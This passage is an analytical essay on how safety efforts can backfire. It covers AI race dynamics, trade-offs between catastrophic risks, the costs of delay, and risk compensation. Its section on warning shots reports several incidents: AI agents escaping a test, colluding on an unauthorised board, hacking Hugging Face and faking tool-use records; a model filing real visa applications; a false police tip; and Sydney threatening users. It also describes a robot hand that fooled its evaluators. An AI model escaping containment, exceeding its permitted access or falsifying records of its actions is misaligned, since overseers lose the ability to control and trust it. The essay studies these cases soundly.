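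Agreements without penalties have the same weakness. In September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, but nobody can enforce it in court. A moral commitment mostly restrains the signatories who take it seriously. Amodei has since argued that only legislation can make every company comply.

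### When the careful lab speeds up the race

The argument against one-sided restraint relies on the assumption that the reckless lab behaves the same way whatever the careful one does. This may be wrong, because a lab with a rival close behind has less time for safety, and investors who see one company succeed may put more money into the others.

In the example, suppose the careful lab's slowdown reduces the pressure on the reckless one, whose failure rate falls from 30% to 20%. Even if the careful lab's chance of winning drops to 50%, total risk is 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 20% = 11.5%, below the original 12.5%. The slowdown lowers total risk as long as it brings the reckless lab's failure rate below 22%.

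Critics of Anthropic think the company adds to the pressure. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported that month. According to the statement, Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision to drop its pause commitments. If the critics are right, the label "careful lab" is misleading, and a measure that holds Anthropic back restrains one of the main causes of the race.

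Amodei (2026) accepts part of this criticism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but maintains that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices. For example, when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in it. Good practices could plausibly spread this way, but the argument comes from the person with the most reason to believe it. It also doesn't show whether the benefits of better practices outweigh the harm from a faster race.

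Safety research can speed up AI too. Elias Schmied notes in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* that people have raised this worry about training models with human feedback and now raise it about methods for testing models and understanding how they work. A lab can therefore speed up its rivals by publishing safety research as well as by releasing products.

There is a similar dispute about races between countries. People who favour racing often describe the competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they seem and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If so, a country can't treat its rival's speed as fixed when choosing its own. *Superintelligence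 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. It also argues that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are probably right that countries respond to each other, but a rival might respond to a slowdown either by relaxing or by speeding up to take the lead. Whether a one-sided slowdown helps or hurts depends on which reaction is stronger, and in the models the answer is mostly an assumption. Events so far don't settle the question either. OpenAI published its call for shared limits a few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, but Pachocki had made a similar proposal eight days earlier, so the delay can't have been the original cause. Better evidence would come from checking whether rivals changed their training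 schedules or moved staff to safety after a company slowed down.

### Has the worry lost its force?

Schmied leaves differential slowdown out of the main part of his list because the idea now feels "somewhat falsified" and has gone out of fashion. He gives three reasons: Anthropic has taken the lead, people worry a bit less about China overtaking the United States than they did a year or two ago, and the AI safety community has less relative power now that larger forces are involved.

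Anthropic's success is some evidence that a company can spend a lot on safety without falling behind. It is weaker evidence that a company can pause without falling behind, since Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause before the policy had forced a long pause. Anyone who agrees with the Center for AI Safety's statement would say Anthropic leads because it wasn't careful enough.

The safety community's loss of relative power could make its efforts more or less likely to backfire. If its members can slow down fewer companies, they can do less harm by slowing the wrong ones. But the companies that still listen to the community are presumably the most careful, so appeals to conscience would still affect them first. This worry is weaker for laws, which governments can apply to careful and reckless companies alike, at least within their own borders.

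That leaves China as the main rival that American laws can't reach. Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, accepts that the lead matters but thinks Americans underestimate it. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones by months. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use this advantage fully without more advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

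When Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead the United States would need before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Without one, officials can always say that the country should get further ahead first. They could avoid this by deciding in advance how much of the lead to give up. If independent tests showed an eight-month lead, for example, a government could allow a slowdown of up to four months and end it early if the lead shrank faster than expected.

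## How reducing one catastrophic risk can raise another

Slowing AI development could leave humanity in more danger, even if every AI company and every country complied. If safe AI would have helped to stop an engineered pandemic, delaying it means more years without that help. Many other projects can also reduce the risk they target while increasing a different one. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) gives the example of nuclear power, which cuts greenhouse gas emissions but helps nuclear weapons to spread.

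Risks affect each other in three main ways. They can share a cause. A war between great powers, for example, would make nuclear attacks, engineered pandemics and reckless AI development more likely. A technology built for protection can also be used to cause harm, since anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth may be able to push another towards it. And reducing one risk can weaken defences against another, for instance if people come to depend on a system that a different disaster would knock out.

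### Adding up two risks

Let a and b be the chances of two existential catastrophes over the next century, and assume that they are independent. An intervention lowers the first by x and raises the second by y. The chance that at least one of them happens falls if:

x(1 − b) > y(1 − a + x)

The brackets matter because preventing the first catastrophe achieves nothing if the second happens anyway, and causing the second does no further harm if the first happens anyway.

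Adding the separate probabilities of two catastrophes overstates the chance of at least one, because it counts every future that contains both twice. The error hardly matters when both risks are small, but when they are large, the sum can move in the opposite direction from the chance of at least one catastrophe. Suppose the risks are independent, and an intervention cuts the first from 20% to 10% and raises the second from 50% to 59%. The sum falls from 70% to 69%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 60% to about 63%.

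Risks with a shared cause can overlap even more. If two catastrophes each have a 10% chance, but both would happen in the same great war and neither would happen otherwise, the total risk is 10% rather than 20%. Preventing only one of them leaves the total risk at 10%, while preventing the war removes both.

Adding up the risks from individual disasters can also give too low a total. Two disasters that humanity would survive separately might be fatal together, and a list of disasters that could each end humanity would include neither.

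### Steering asteroids

The astronomer Carl Sagan did much to popularise the worry about asteroid deflection that Thorstad mentions. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) put the risk of a natural impact big enough to disrupt civilisation at one in a few thousand per century. They thought the chance of someone misusing deflection technology was "unknown but probably much higher".

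If the natural risk of a catastrophic impact is one in 5,000 per century, or about one in 500,000 per year, a technology that eliminated it would do more harm than good if it added a larger risk of an equally bad human-caused impact. Nobody can rule out a risk that small by saying that only a madman would cause an impact. Sagan and Ostro point out that madmen sometimes run modern industrial states, and that Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany in 1945.

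The method they discuss uses a series of nuclear explosions to change an asteroid's path. They considered it harder to aim a harmless asteroid at Earth than to turn a dangerous one away, but not by orders of magnitude. By their calculation, explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer one known asteroid, 1991 OA, into Earth in 2070. Astronomers then knew of only about 100 large asteroids that cross Earth's orbit, and roughly one of those per century would come close enough to use. The Space Guard Survey also makes an attack easier to plan, because an attacker with a nearly complete list of the estimated 2,000 might have to wait only a few years for a suitable asteroid.

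Sagan and Ostro still supported the survey, but wanted to postpone deflection technology until somebody found an object on a collision course. They expected decades of warning, so waiting would add almost no risk. Having that much time greatly strengthens the case against developing the technology early. If there would be time to build a defence in 99% of cases, having one ready removes only 1% of the natural risk, and a misuse risk of one in 500,000 per *century* would cancel the benefit. The main exception is comets from the outer solar system, which might be detected only a few months before impact. Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against those was probably unaffordable and would create risks that were even less acceptable.

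Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* replies that asteroids would make terrible weapons. Hitting Earth takes more accurate steering than missing it, and defenders who saw an asteroid coming could push it away again. They would have time, because even a very fast asteroid would take more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth. A government would also struggle to use an asteroid as a threat, since it might arrive after the dispute was over. A group that wanted to kill everyone could make biological weapons for much less money.

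These are good reasons to think few people would want such a weapon, but they don't show that the chance of misuse is below one in 500,000 a year. The argument that defenders could push the asteroid away again also assumes they have already built a deflection system. The argument about cheaper weapons is more useful, because someone who would otherwise have used a virus adds little to the total risk by using an asteroid instead. Founders Pledge thinks the danger may grow if people settle other planets, since a colony on Mars could bombard Earth without harming itself.

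For now, the benefit and the harm of early deflection work both look tiny, and waiting would preserve most of the benefit. Still, NASA has already done some of this work, and it successfully tested asteroid deflection in 2022.

### Cooling the planet and then stopping

Solar geoengineering, which Buhler's Lola was thinking of funding, could be more dangerous to stop than to start. Baum and colleagues examine a version that puts reflective particles into the stratosphere. The particles fall out within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If the injections stopped, temperatures could rise by around 2°C per decade, about ten times the rate at the time of the study, until they were as high as they would have been without geoengineering.

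Everyone would have a strong reason to continue the injections, which might cost only several billion dollars a year, so Baum and colleagues ask what could force them to end. If many countries could each continue alone, it would take something like a large nuclear war or a pandemic much worse than the 1918 flu, since even a disaster on the scale of the Second World War, or of the First World War and the 1918 flu combined, wouldn't be enough. Survivors of a catastrophe that ended the injections might be growing food by hand in isolated farming regions, just as the climate began to change so fast that they didn't know which crops to plant.

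In simplified form, their analysis implies that geoengineering lowers the risk of permanently destroying advanced civilisation if:

q > k × h

Here q is the chance that climate change alone would destroy it, k is the chance of a collapse big enough to stop the injections, and h is how much the sudden warming would raise the chance that such a collapse is fatal. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a talk by a researcher who studies geoengineering, cites Toby Ord's estimate of 0.1% for the existential risk from climate change. If q were 0.1% and k were 5%, geoengineering would raise the total risk whenever h was above two percentage points. Nobody has a good estimate of h, and Baum and colleagues say there is "virtually zero understanding" of how well an already collapsed society could cope.

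The rule also assumes that geoengineering doesn't affect the chance of a collapse. Geoengineering might lower that chance by making society more resilient, or raise it if countries that benefit from warming objected and the dispute led to war. Climate change could also weaken society enough to make other disasters fatal, in which case 0.1% is too low for q.

*Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* describes a continuing debate about how serious and how manageable a sudden stop would be. Since the particles take years to fall, a short break might do little damage if even one capable country survived to restart the injections. Baum and colleagues therefore suggest giving several regions the equipment to continue. They also suggest injecting less, which reduces the cooling but makes a sudden stop less harmful, and cutting emissions, which helps with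 or without geoengineering.

A more controversial suggestion is that it could be right not to develop the technology at all. A future government facing terrible heatwaves might use it even if doing so put humanity's survival at risk, although supporters of research often describe it as insurance. Not developing it would prevent that choice, much as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the ship so that he couldn't give in to the Sirens. This argument works only if future leaders are likely to choose badly, but they will probably know much more about k and h than anyone does now.

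### Who controls AI

If only a few organisations control advanced AI, it may be easier to stop AI systems from escaping human control, but it is also easier for a small group of people to seize power and keep it.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, said in 80,000 Hours' October 2025 podcast *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that he worries both about AI taking over the world and about the wrong humans doing so. He thinks reducing either risk can increase the other. In his view, almost anything that touches AI policy centralises or decentralises power, and so has a chance approaching 50% of doing harm.

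Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a think tank on technology and security, told 80,000 Hours the next month that two companies can reach an agreement more easily than ten and are easier for a government to regulate. But she added that if they avoid disaster, a handful of people will control a very powerful technology, and she thinks history shows that such concentrations of power usually end badly for everyone else.

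Rob Wiblin, who interviewed them both, noted in a passage reproduced in DiGiovanni's *Quotes* that the best policy depends on which risk is bigger. Equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. Imagine a policy that concentrates AI in fewer hands, cuts that chance by 30% of its value, and adds three percentage points to the chance of a lasting tyranny in futures where humans keep control:

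| Chance of losing control without the policy | Reduction from the policy | Added chance of tyranny | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 points | 3 points | Falls by 12 points |
| 10% | 3 points | 3 points | None |
| 0.1% | 0.03 points | 3 points | Rises by 2.97 points |

DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can weigh such effects precisely enough without an arbitrary choice. That seems true of someone who takes the whole range of estimates seriously, but not of someone with good reasons to favour one end. The table also treats the two outcomes as equally bad. Karnofsky suspects that a human dictator might be more likely than an AI to cause suffering on purpose, which would be a reason against concentration.

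Wiblin suggested preparing policies in both directions and choosing between them later. Karnofsky objected that giving a government more options isn't neutral, because nobody knows who will be in power when it uses them. Geoengineering research raises much the same worry.

Toner rejects both maximum concentration and maximum diffusion. If concentration proves necessary, she wants safeguards and a plan for spreading power out again. Rose Hadshar, a researcher who spoke to Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, suggests making sure that several branches of government have access to the best AI systems, which would help to separate control of AI from its development. The number of developers is a crude measure of concentration, because ten companies could all end up obeying the same leader, and a single project could answer to a legislature and the courts as well as a president.

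Some security work could reduce both risks. Karnofsky favours protecting AI systems from hidden loyalties, which a would-be dictator or a misaligned AI might plant in them. But Wiblin suggested that fear of sabotage might discourage countries from racing to build military AI. If so, better protection would remove a reason for caution. Karnofsky thought frightened countries might race anyway. The protection still looks worthwhile because it works directly against both risks, whereas it does harm only if fear would otherwise have slowed governments down.

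### The cost of waiting

Delaying AI leaves people exposed for longer to any danger that AI would have reduced. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* turns this into a rule. Let S be the chance that superintelligence would go well if developers launched it now, and m the chance per year that something else ends humanity first. Waiting improves humanity's prospects as long as:

(yearly increase in S) / S > m

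If S is 80% and another year of research would raise it to 81%, the left side is 1.25%. Waiting is then worthwhile unless the other risks add up to more than about 1.25% a year. In the model, a successful launch would end those other risks and nothing else can. If so, humanity should eventually launch even a very dangerous system, because a constant background risk would otherwise kill everyone sooner or later.

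Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies similar reasoning to people alive today, whose main background risk is ordinary death. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then lengthen their lives on average unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone. If safety research lowers a starting risk of 20% by a tenth each year, he finds that waiting about eight months is justified.

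Bostrom sets aside the question of how to minimise existential risk, and asking it changes the answer enormously. Ordinary deaths are terrible but don't end humanity, so the yearly risk that counts against waiting is much lower. The table keeps his assumptions about AI and applies the simple rule to humanity's survival:

| Background risk during the delay | Risk per year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
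| Death of people now alive (Bostrom's model) | 2.5% | 8 months |
| End of humanity, high figure | 1% | 8 years |
| End of humanity, low figure | 0.1% | 29 years |

The extinction figures are invented. Waiting 29 years makes sense only if research keeps cutting the risk by a tenth every year and nobody else launches first. If research did not reduce the risk at all, the same rule would favour launching at once.

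The background risk could also change during a pause. If existing AI already helped people make biological weapons but couldn't yet do much to stop them, a pause would prolong a particularly dangerous period. Bostrom often favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment, and warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

Existing AI systems may also be dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of operating a model, which builds up every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances. Slowing development adds months of operating danger, and it reduces the danger of moving to stronger models only if people use the time to make AI safer.

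Gan's main scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It has a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. Adding a six-month pause, during which existing models carry a 1% risk per month, raises that chance to about 76% if safety research achieves nothing. If the research halves the danger at every later point, the chance falls to about 53%. In this scenario, a useless pause adds little risk compared with what a productive one would remove. Gan finds that a later pause can be better if researchers learn more from stronger models, although it comes too late to prevent the earlier danger.

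Researchers may also use the time to learn how dangerous the technology is. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models both benefits of going slowly and assumes that harms become harder to fix once people use a technology widely.

How much risk is acceptable in pursuing AI depends heavily on how one values its benefits. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who is even moderately averse to risk accepts very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up economic growth. Bostrom finds a much stronger case for faster development when he counts longer lifespans as a benefit, but his main results leave out everyone who might be born later. For a longtermist, delay is bad mostly because it prolongs exposure to other existential risks, so the case for speed depends on how strong the evidence is that AI would reduce them.

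### Extinction and vast suffering

Some altruists worry most about futures containing far more suffering than Earth has ever seen, perhaps caused by cruel governments or the mistreatment of enormous numbers of digital minds. Projects that prevent extinction leave more time for such futures to come about.

Suppose that each year there is a 0.2% chance of extinction and a 0.01% chance that humanity enters a future of vast suffering, and that neither can be undone. Over a century, halving the yearly extinction risk lowers the chance of extinction from about 18% to 9.5%, but raises the chance of vast suffering from 0.90% to 0.95%, because humanity is more likely to survive long enough to enter such a future. Someone who considered vast suffering more than about 190 times as bad as extinction would think the reduction did more harm than good. Over an unlimited period, the chance that humanity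 ends up in vast suffering rather than extinction would rise from about 5% to 9%.

These figures do not show whether human survival is good overall, and they were calculated as if the project had no effect on how people behave. That is roughly true of a pandemic shelter, which keeps people alive without making them kinder. Preventing wars between powerful states could lower both risks. AI safety research is harder to classify, because it might prevent a misaligned AI from causing suffering but might also help a cruel ruler control an obedient AI.

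### Studying risks together

*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises treating AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as separate problems. The danger to someone with a peanut allergy comes from the peanut, the allergy and being near peanuts. Similarly, it would be pointless to single out one factor as "the" risk if global trade spread a disease, governments restricted transport to contain it, and the restrictions combined with climate change to cause a famine.

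Baum and colleagues make a similar criticism, and their geoengineering scenario supports it, since someone who studied only climate change or only pandemics could easily miss that scenario. But the talk also argues that the world is too complex for anyone to predict these chains of events, which makes it hard to say which projects to fund. It concedes that caution doesn't clearly favor any option when all of them are dangerous. Specialists are still needed, because estimating k takes knowledge of pandemics and nuclear war, and estimating h takes knowledge of farming and the climate.

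A more hopeful reply is that many measures lower several risks at once. Founders Pledge recommends strengthening arms control in general instead of trying to predict the next weapon. Better international cooperation seems even more promising because it could make war less likely and help countries manage asteroids, geoengineering and AI.

International cooperation seems to reduce the risk from asteroid deflection, since countries that shared their tracking data would find it harder to redirect an asteroid secretly. Its effect on geoengineering is mixed. Baum and colleagues expect a broad coalition to be much less likely than a single country to stop stratospheric aerosol injections. But the coalition could also continue the injections for so long as emissions rose that a sudden stop would cause far more warming. And since only a global collapse could make the coalition stop, no healthy region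 would be left to help the others.

For AI, cooperation could bring back the problem of concentrated power. An international body strong enough to prevent any country from building dangerous AI might also be strong enough to make itself permanent. Supporters therefore have to specify which kind of cooperation they mean, because an agreement to publish asteroid orbits is very different from a world AI authority. The size of each change in risk also matters, not just the number of risks a measure lowers. A measure that cuts five independent risks by 0.1 percentage points each but raises a sixth by a full point usually increases the total risk.

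Food stockpiles and self-sufficient farming communities do better on this test. They could help people survive many kinds of collapse, including one that ended geoengineering, without giving anyone a new weapon or much power over other people. But they would do little for someone whose main worry is vast suffering, because they keep humanity alive without making its future better.

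## How gains in safety can reduce caution

A safety measure can work as intended and still leave people in more danger, because they may become less careful in response. Drivers with better brakes may drive faster. If safety measures have so far prevented AI disasters, politicians may see no need for AI laws. A company that has fixed a model's obvious faults may release it before anyone finds the others.

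### Can a disaster make people safer?

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, imagines a nuclear war that has a 5% chance of ending humanity but frightens the survivors into taking existential risk more seriously for the next 10,000 years. Suppose this lowers the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of surviving all 100 centuries is then higher with the war than without it:

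Without the war: 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13.3%

With the war: 0.95 × 0.981¹⁰⁰ ≈ 14.0%

Schwitzgebel wants to show, without advocating war, how easy it is to invent a story in which a terrible event helps the distant future, and how hard it is to say why the opposite story deserves more weight.

This story depends on people remembering the war's lesson for a very long time. With such a small reduction in risk, the lesson would have to last about 5,000 years just to make up for the 5% chance that the war kills everyone. If the war halved the risk per century, the lesson would still have to last about 500 years.

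The philosopher Richard Chappell had already criticised an earlier version of the argument in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022). He wrote that two years into the COVID-19 pandemic, governments still weren't investing seriously in preventing the next one. He therefore doubted that a rebuilt civilisation would learn much from a tragedy in its distant past, and he saw a serious risk that civilisation would never fully rebuild. Schwitzgebel replied in the comments that a permanent loss of knowledge seemed unlikely, and that a war would also delay more dangerous technologies, giving people time to become wiser. Chappell answered that roving bands trying to survive a nuclear winter would be poorly placed to become wiser.

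Chappell also thinks we should presume that whatever makes people richer, healthier and more capable is good for the long-term future, unless we have a specific reason to think otherwise. Schwitzgebel objects that greater technological ability is why the 21st century is more dangerous than the 17th. That is a good reason to doubt the presumption, but it doesn't make the war a good bet. Chappell seems right that the war's benefits are much more speculative than its harms.

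The argument is more plausible for small disasters. An accident that kills a hundred people adds almost nothing to the risk of extinction, so if it made people more cautious for even twenty years, it might lower that risk overall. In that case, a safety measure that prevented the accident would save a hundred lives but make extinction slightly more likely.

People have a mixed record of learning from disasters and near misses. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, but they kept large nuclear forces ready to launch, and early-warning systems later gave false alarms. COVID-19 caused at least 15 million excess deaths and led to surprisingly little preparation for the next pandemic. Aviation has done much better. Investigators study crashes and close calls in detail, and flying has become extremely safe. But few existential risks offer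 as many chances to learn from similar events. Planes of the same type make millions of similar flights, so a fault that causes one crash could easily cause another, and engineers can check whether a repair works.

### AI's warning shots

The AI industry has had several small disasters that could serve as warnings. In 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, that threatened some users. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) suggests that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft hadn't trained the chatbot better. The company could probably have hidden the problem with existing methods, but those methods might not have worked on more capable systems. Instead, the chatbot did little harm, and many people learned that AI can behave in ways its makers don't intend.

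A much more serious warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, an independent review found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

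Two days after the disclosure, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies only to incidents outside structured testing and only to systems companies offer to others. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

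Other efforts to pass a law have also been slow. In September, ten House members from both parties called the recent incidents "warning shots" and asked for urgent legislation, but President Trump argued that the government already had enough authority. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that a Senate hearing at the end of the month closed without agreement on next steps. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, some of their incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 4 December, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) found no clear consensus on what a law should contain, although 64% of Americans in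 a September poll thought AI was developing too fast.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the federal response. The White House's AI task force told developers to disclose such incidents immediately, and within about a week three agencies had published voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to them.

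Warnings have changed what officials discuss and what they ask companies to do, but five months is too short to tell whether lasting safeguards will follow. A warning can also prompt the wrong response. After a cyberattack by AI agents, for example, a government might conclude that it needs more powerful AI for defence.

None of this is a good reason to let accidents happen. There have already been several incidents, and people would probably learn less from the next one than from the first. People can also learn from accidents they prevent. The new guidance covers near misses as well as incidents, so a company that stops an agent just in time can still tell others what almost happened.

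It is difficult to get companies to report incidents candidly. Hoefer points out that a candid report would also help anyone suing or prosecuting the company, because it might show what engineers knew and when. Companies may also not notice an incident right away. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company didn't detect it until late September.

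### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Safety research can also make people think they are safer than they are. Holden Karnofsky gives two examples in an interview passage reproduced in *Quotes*. Alignment researchers might get people excited about a method that then fails, when another method would have worked. Or their method might work, but people might overestimate how much of the problem it has solved and move on to other things.

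Guest and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. First, the people who decide whether to release a system may misjudge it. In one experiment, researchers used human judgements to train a robot hand to grasp objects, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Second, a method may work on today's systems but not on future ones, so the low risk is temporary. Third, companies may do safety research mainly to look responsible, which Guest and colleagues call safety-washing.

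In 2023, Guest and colleagues considered it hypothetical that an AI might strategically deceive its makers to seem safe. The review of the Hugging Face incident found that OpenAI's agents had explored ways to conceal or manipulate records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated, agents had successfully faked records of using software tools, though on a small scale. This makes a clean record weaker evidence of good behaviour, even though it isn't the long-term scheming that Guest and colleagues had in mind.

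Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that work on highly visible safety problems could have little value or even do harm. Company leaders and governments are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while they can see unsolved safety problems, but leaders may release it without noticing problems that are obscure or hard to understand. Solving a visible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones. This can happen even if nobody misjudges the evidence in front of them.

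Suppose researchers need six years to solve a visible problem, or three with extra funding. They also have a 10% chance each year of solving a hidden problem. Each problem still unsolved at release has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Extra funding for the visible problem | When leaders release the AI | Chance the hidden problem is unsolved | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Year 6, after waiting for a solution | 53% | 10.6% |
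| No | Year 3, without a solution | 73% | 31.7% |
| Yes | Year 3, with a solution | 73% | 14.6% |

If leaders would have waited without the funding, it raises the risk from 10.6% to 14.6%. If competition would have made them go ahead in year 3 anyway, the funding cuts the risk by more than half. With these numbers, the funding raises the overall risk only if there is more than an 81% chance that they would have waited.

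That places a lot of trust in AI companies' willingness to wait. Even after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it released a successor by November. Dai's argument is more convincing for problems so obvious that a system would be useless or unsellable until somebody solved them. Companies will usually pay for that work themselves, so a donor who funds it may achieve little except an earlier release.

The example also assumes that work on one problem doesn't help with the other, but it might. A better way to read a model's internal workings, for instance, could reveal faults that nobody was looking for.

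One commenter largely agreed with Dai's conclusion but wasn't very worried that progress on visible problems would give people unfounded confidence. Dai's argument doesn't require such confidence, since leaders could be right about every problem they know of and still release the system too early.

An alternative is to make the hidden problems visible. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists some that Dai has tried to explain, including people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy if we rely on them for safety research. Dai feels somewhat hopeless about getting the relevant people to understand them all. This approach, too, helps only if leaders are willing to wait for solutions.

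### Safer technology gets more use

People may take more risks with a technology *because* it has become safer, even if they know exactly how safe it is. Economists call this risk compensation.

Suppose a company would deploy a dangerous AI system in ten places, with a 2% risk of catastrophe in each. The total risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. Researchers then halve the risk of each deployment to 1%, and the company responds by deploying the system in 25 places. The total risk rises to 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22.2%. With 20 deployments, the total risk would have stayed about the same, because doubling the number of deployments roughly cancels out the benefit of halving a small risk in each.

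Philip Trammell examines when this happens in *Notes on risk compensation*. In his model, outsiders do an amount S of safety work, and a lab then chooses how capable to make its AI, C. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it rises with safety work and falls with capability. The lab gets a utility of 0 in a catastrophe and C + k otherwise, where k is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. To maximise its expected utility, it chooses C = S − k, or no AI if S is less than k.

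The table uses k = 1 and compares a lab that can always benefit from more capability with one that has no use for more than 3 units.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 100 | 99 | 37% | 3 | 97% |

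Without a limit, every improvement in safety makes a catastrophe more likely, because the lab responds by taking enough extra risk to outweigh it. With a limit, safety work does harm at first and then a lot of good. Trammell thinks aviation followed the second pattern. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers gain little from a pilot who flies recklessly.

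Compensation also depends on timing. A lab can't respond to safety work that outsiders do after it has made its choice. If outsiders do the work first, the lab may also cut back on its own safety research, an effect the model leaves out.

In practice, people often offset only part of a safety gain. Trammell cites a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, which found that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The evidence for a large effect seems especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where driving slightly faster can win a race. But the long-term record on ordinary roads is better than Peltzman's result suggests. American road deaths per mile have fallen by roughly three quarters since the mid-1960s, though total deaths have fallen much less because people now drive more than three times as far. Better roads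 and medical care explain some of the improvement, and people would have driven more anyway as they became richer, so these figures can't isolate the effect of safer cars.

Trammell doesn't claim to know whether AI is more like ordinary driving or a NASCAR race. Companies are competing and still see enormous benefits in greater capability, which suggests strong compensation. A possible example he mentions is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people rate more highly. This made models more reliable, which may have made labs comfortable releasing more capable ones.

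Companies also have a reason to accept more risk than the rest of society would. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion from releasing a system and lose $100 billion in a catastrophe. It will release the system once the risk falls below 10%. If society would gain $50 billion and lose $10 trillion, the release is worthwhile only if the risk is below 0.5%. Safety work that cuts the risk from 15% to 5% therefore leads the company to release a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, which creates a 5% chance of catastrophe. Guest and colleagues call the range between the two thresholds the dangerous valley.

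### Rivals who are almost cautious

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) finds a similar effect in a race between two states. At each stage, a state can wait and learn more about a technology, deploy a weaker version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The last option gives it the best chance of winning but the highest risk of a disaster that harms both sides.

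In one numerical example, two states are racing, they are only moderately hostile, and one is behind. If the risk of disaster from the most powerful version is below about 17%, both states deploy it throughout the race. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind holds back. Above 20%, the leader waits as well, and if its rival catches up, both deploy only the weaker version. A safety improvement that cuts the risk from just above 20% to just below it therefore makes the race more dangerous overall. These results hold if the states settle on the safest pair of strategies that neither would want to abandon.

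If both states already deploy the most powerful version at every stage, making it safer can only help, because they have nothing riskier to switch to. Very hostile states reach that point sooner, so safety research is less likely to backfire between them than between rivals who still show some restraint. Reducing hostility never increases the risk in the model, but it means a safety improvement has to be larger to be sure of helping.

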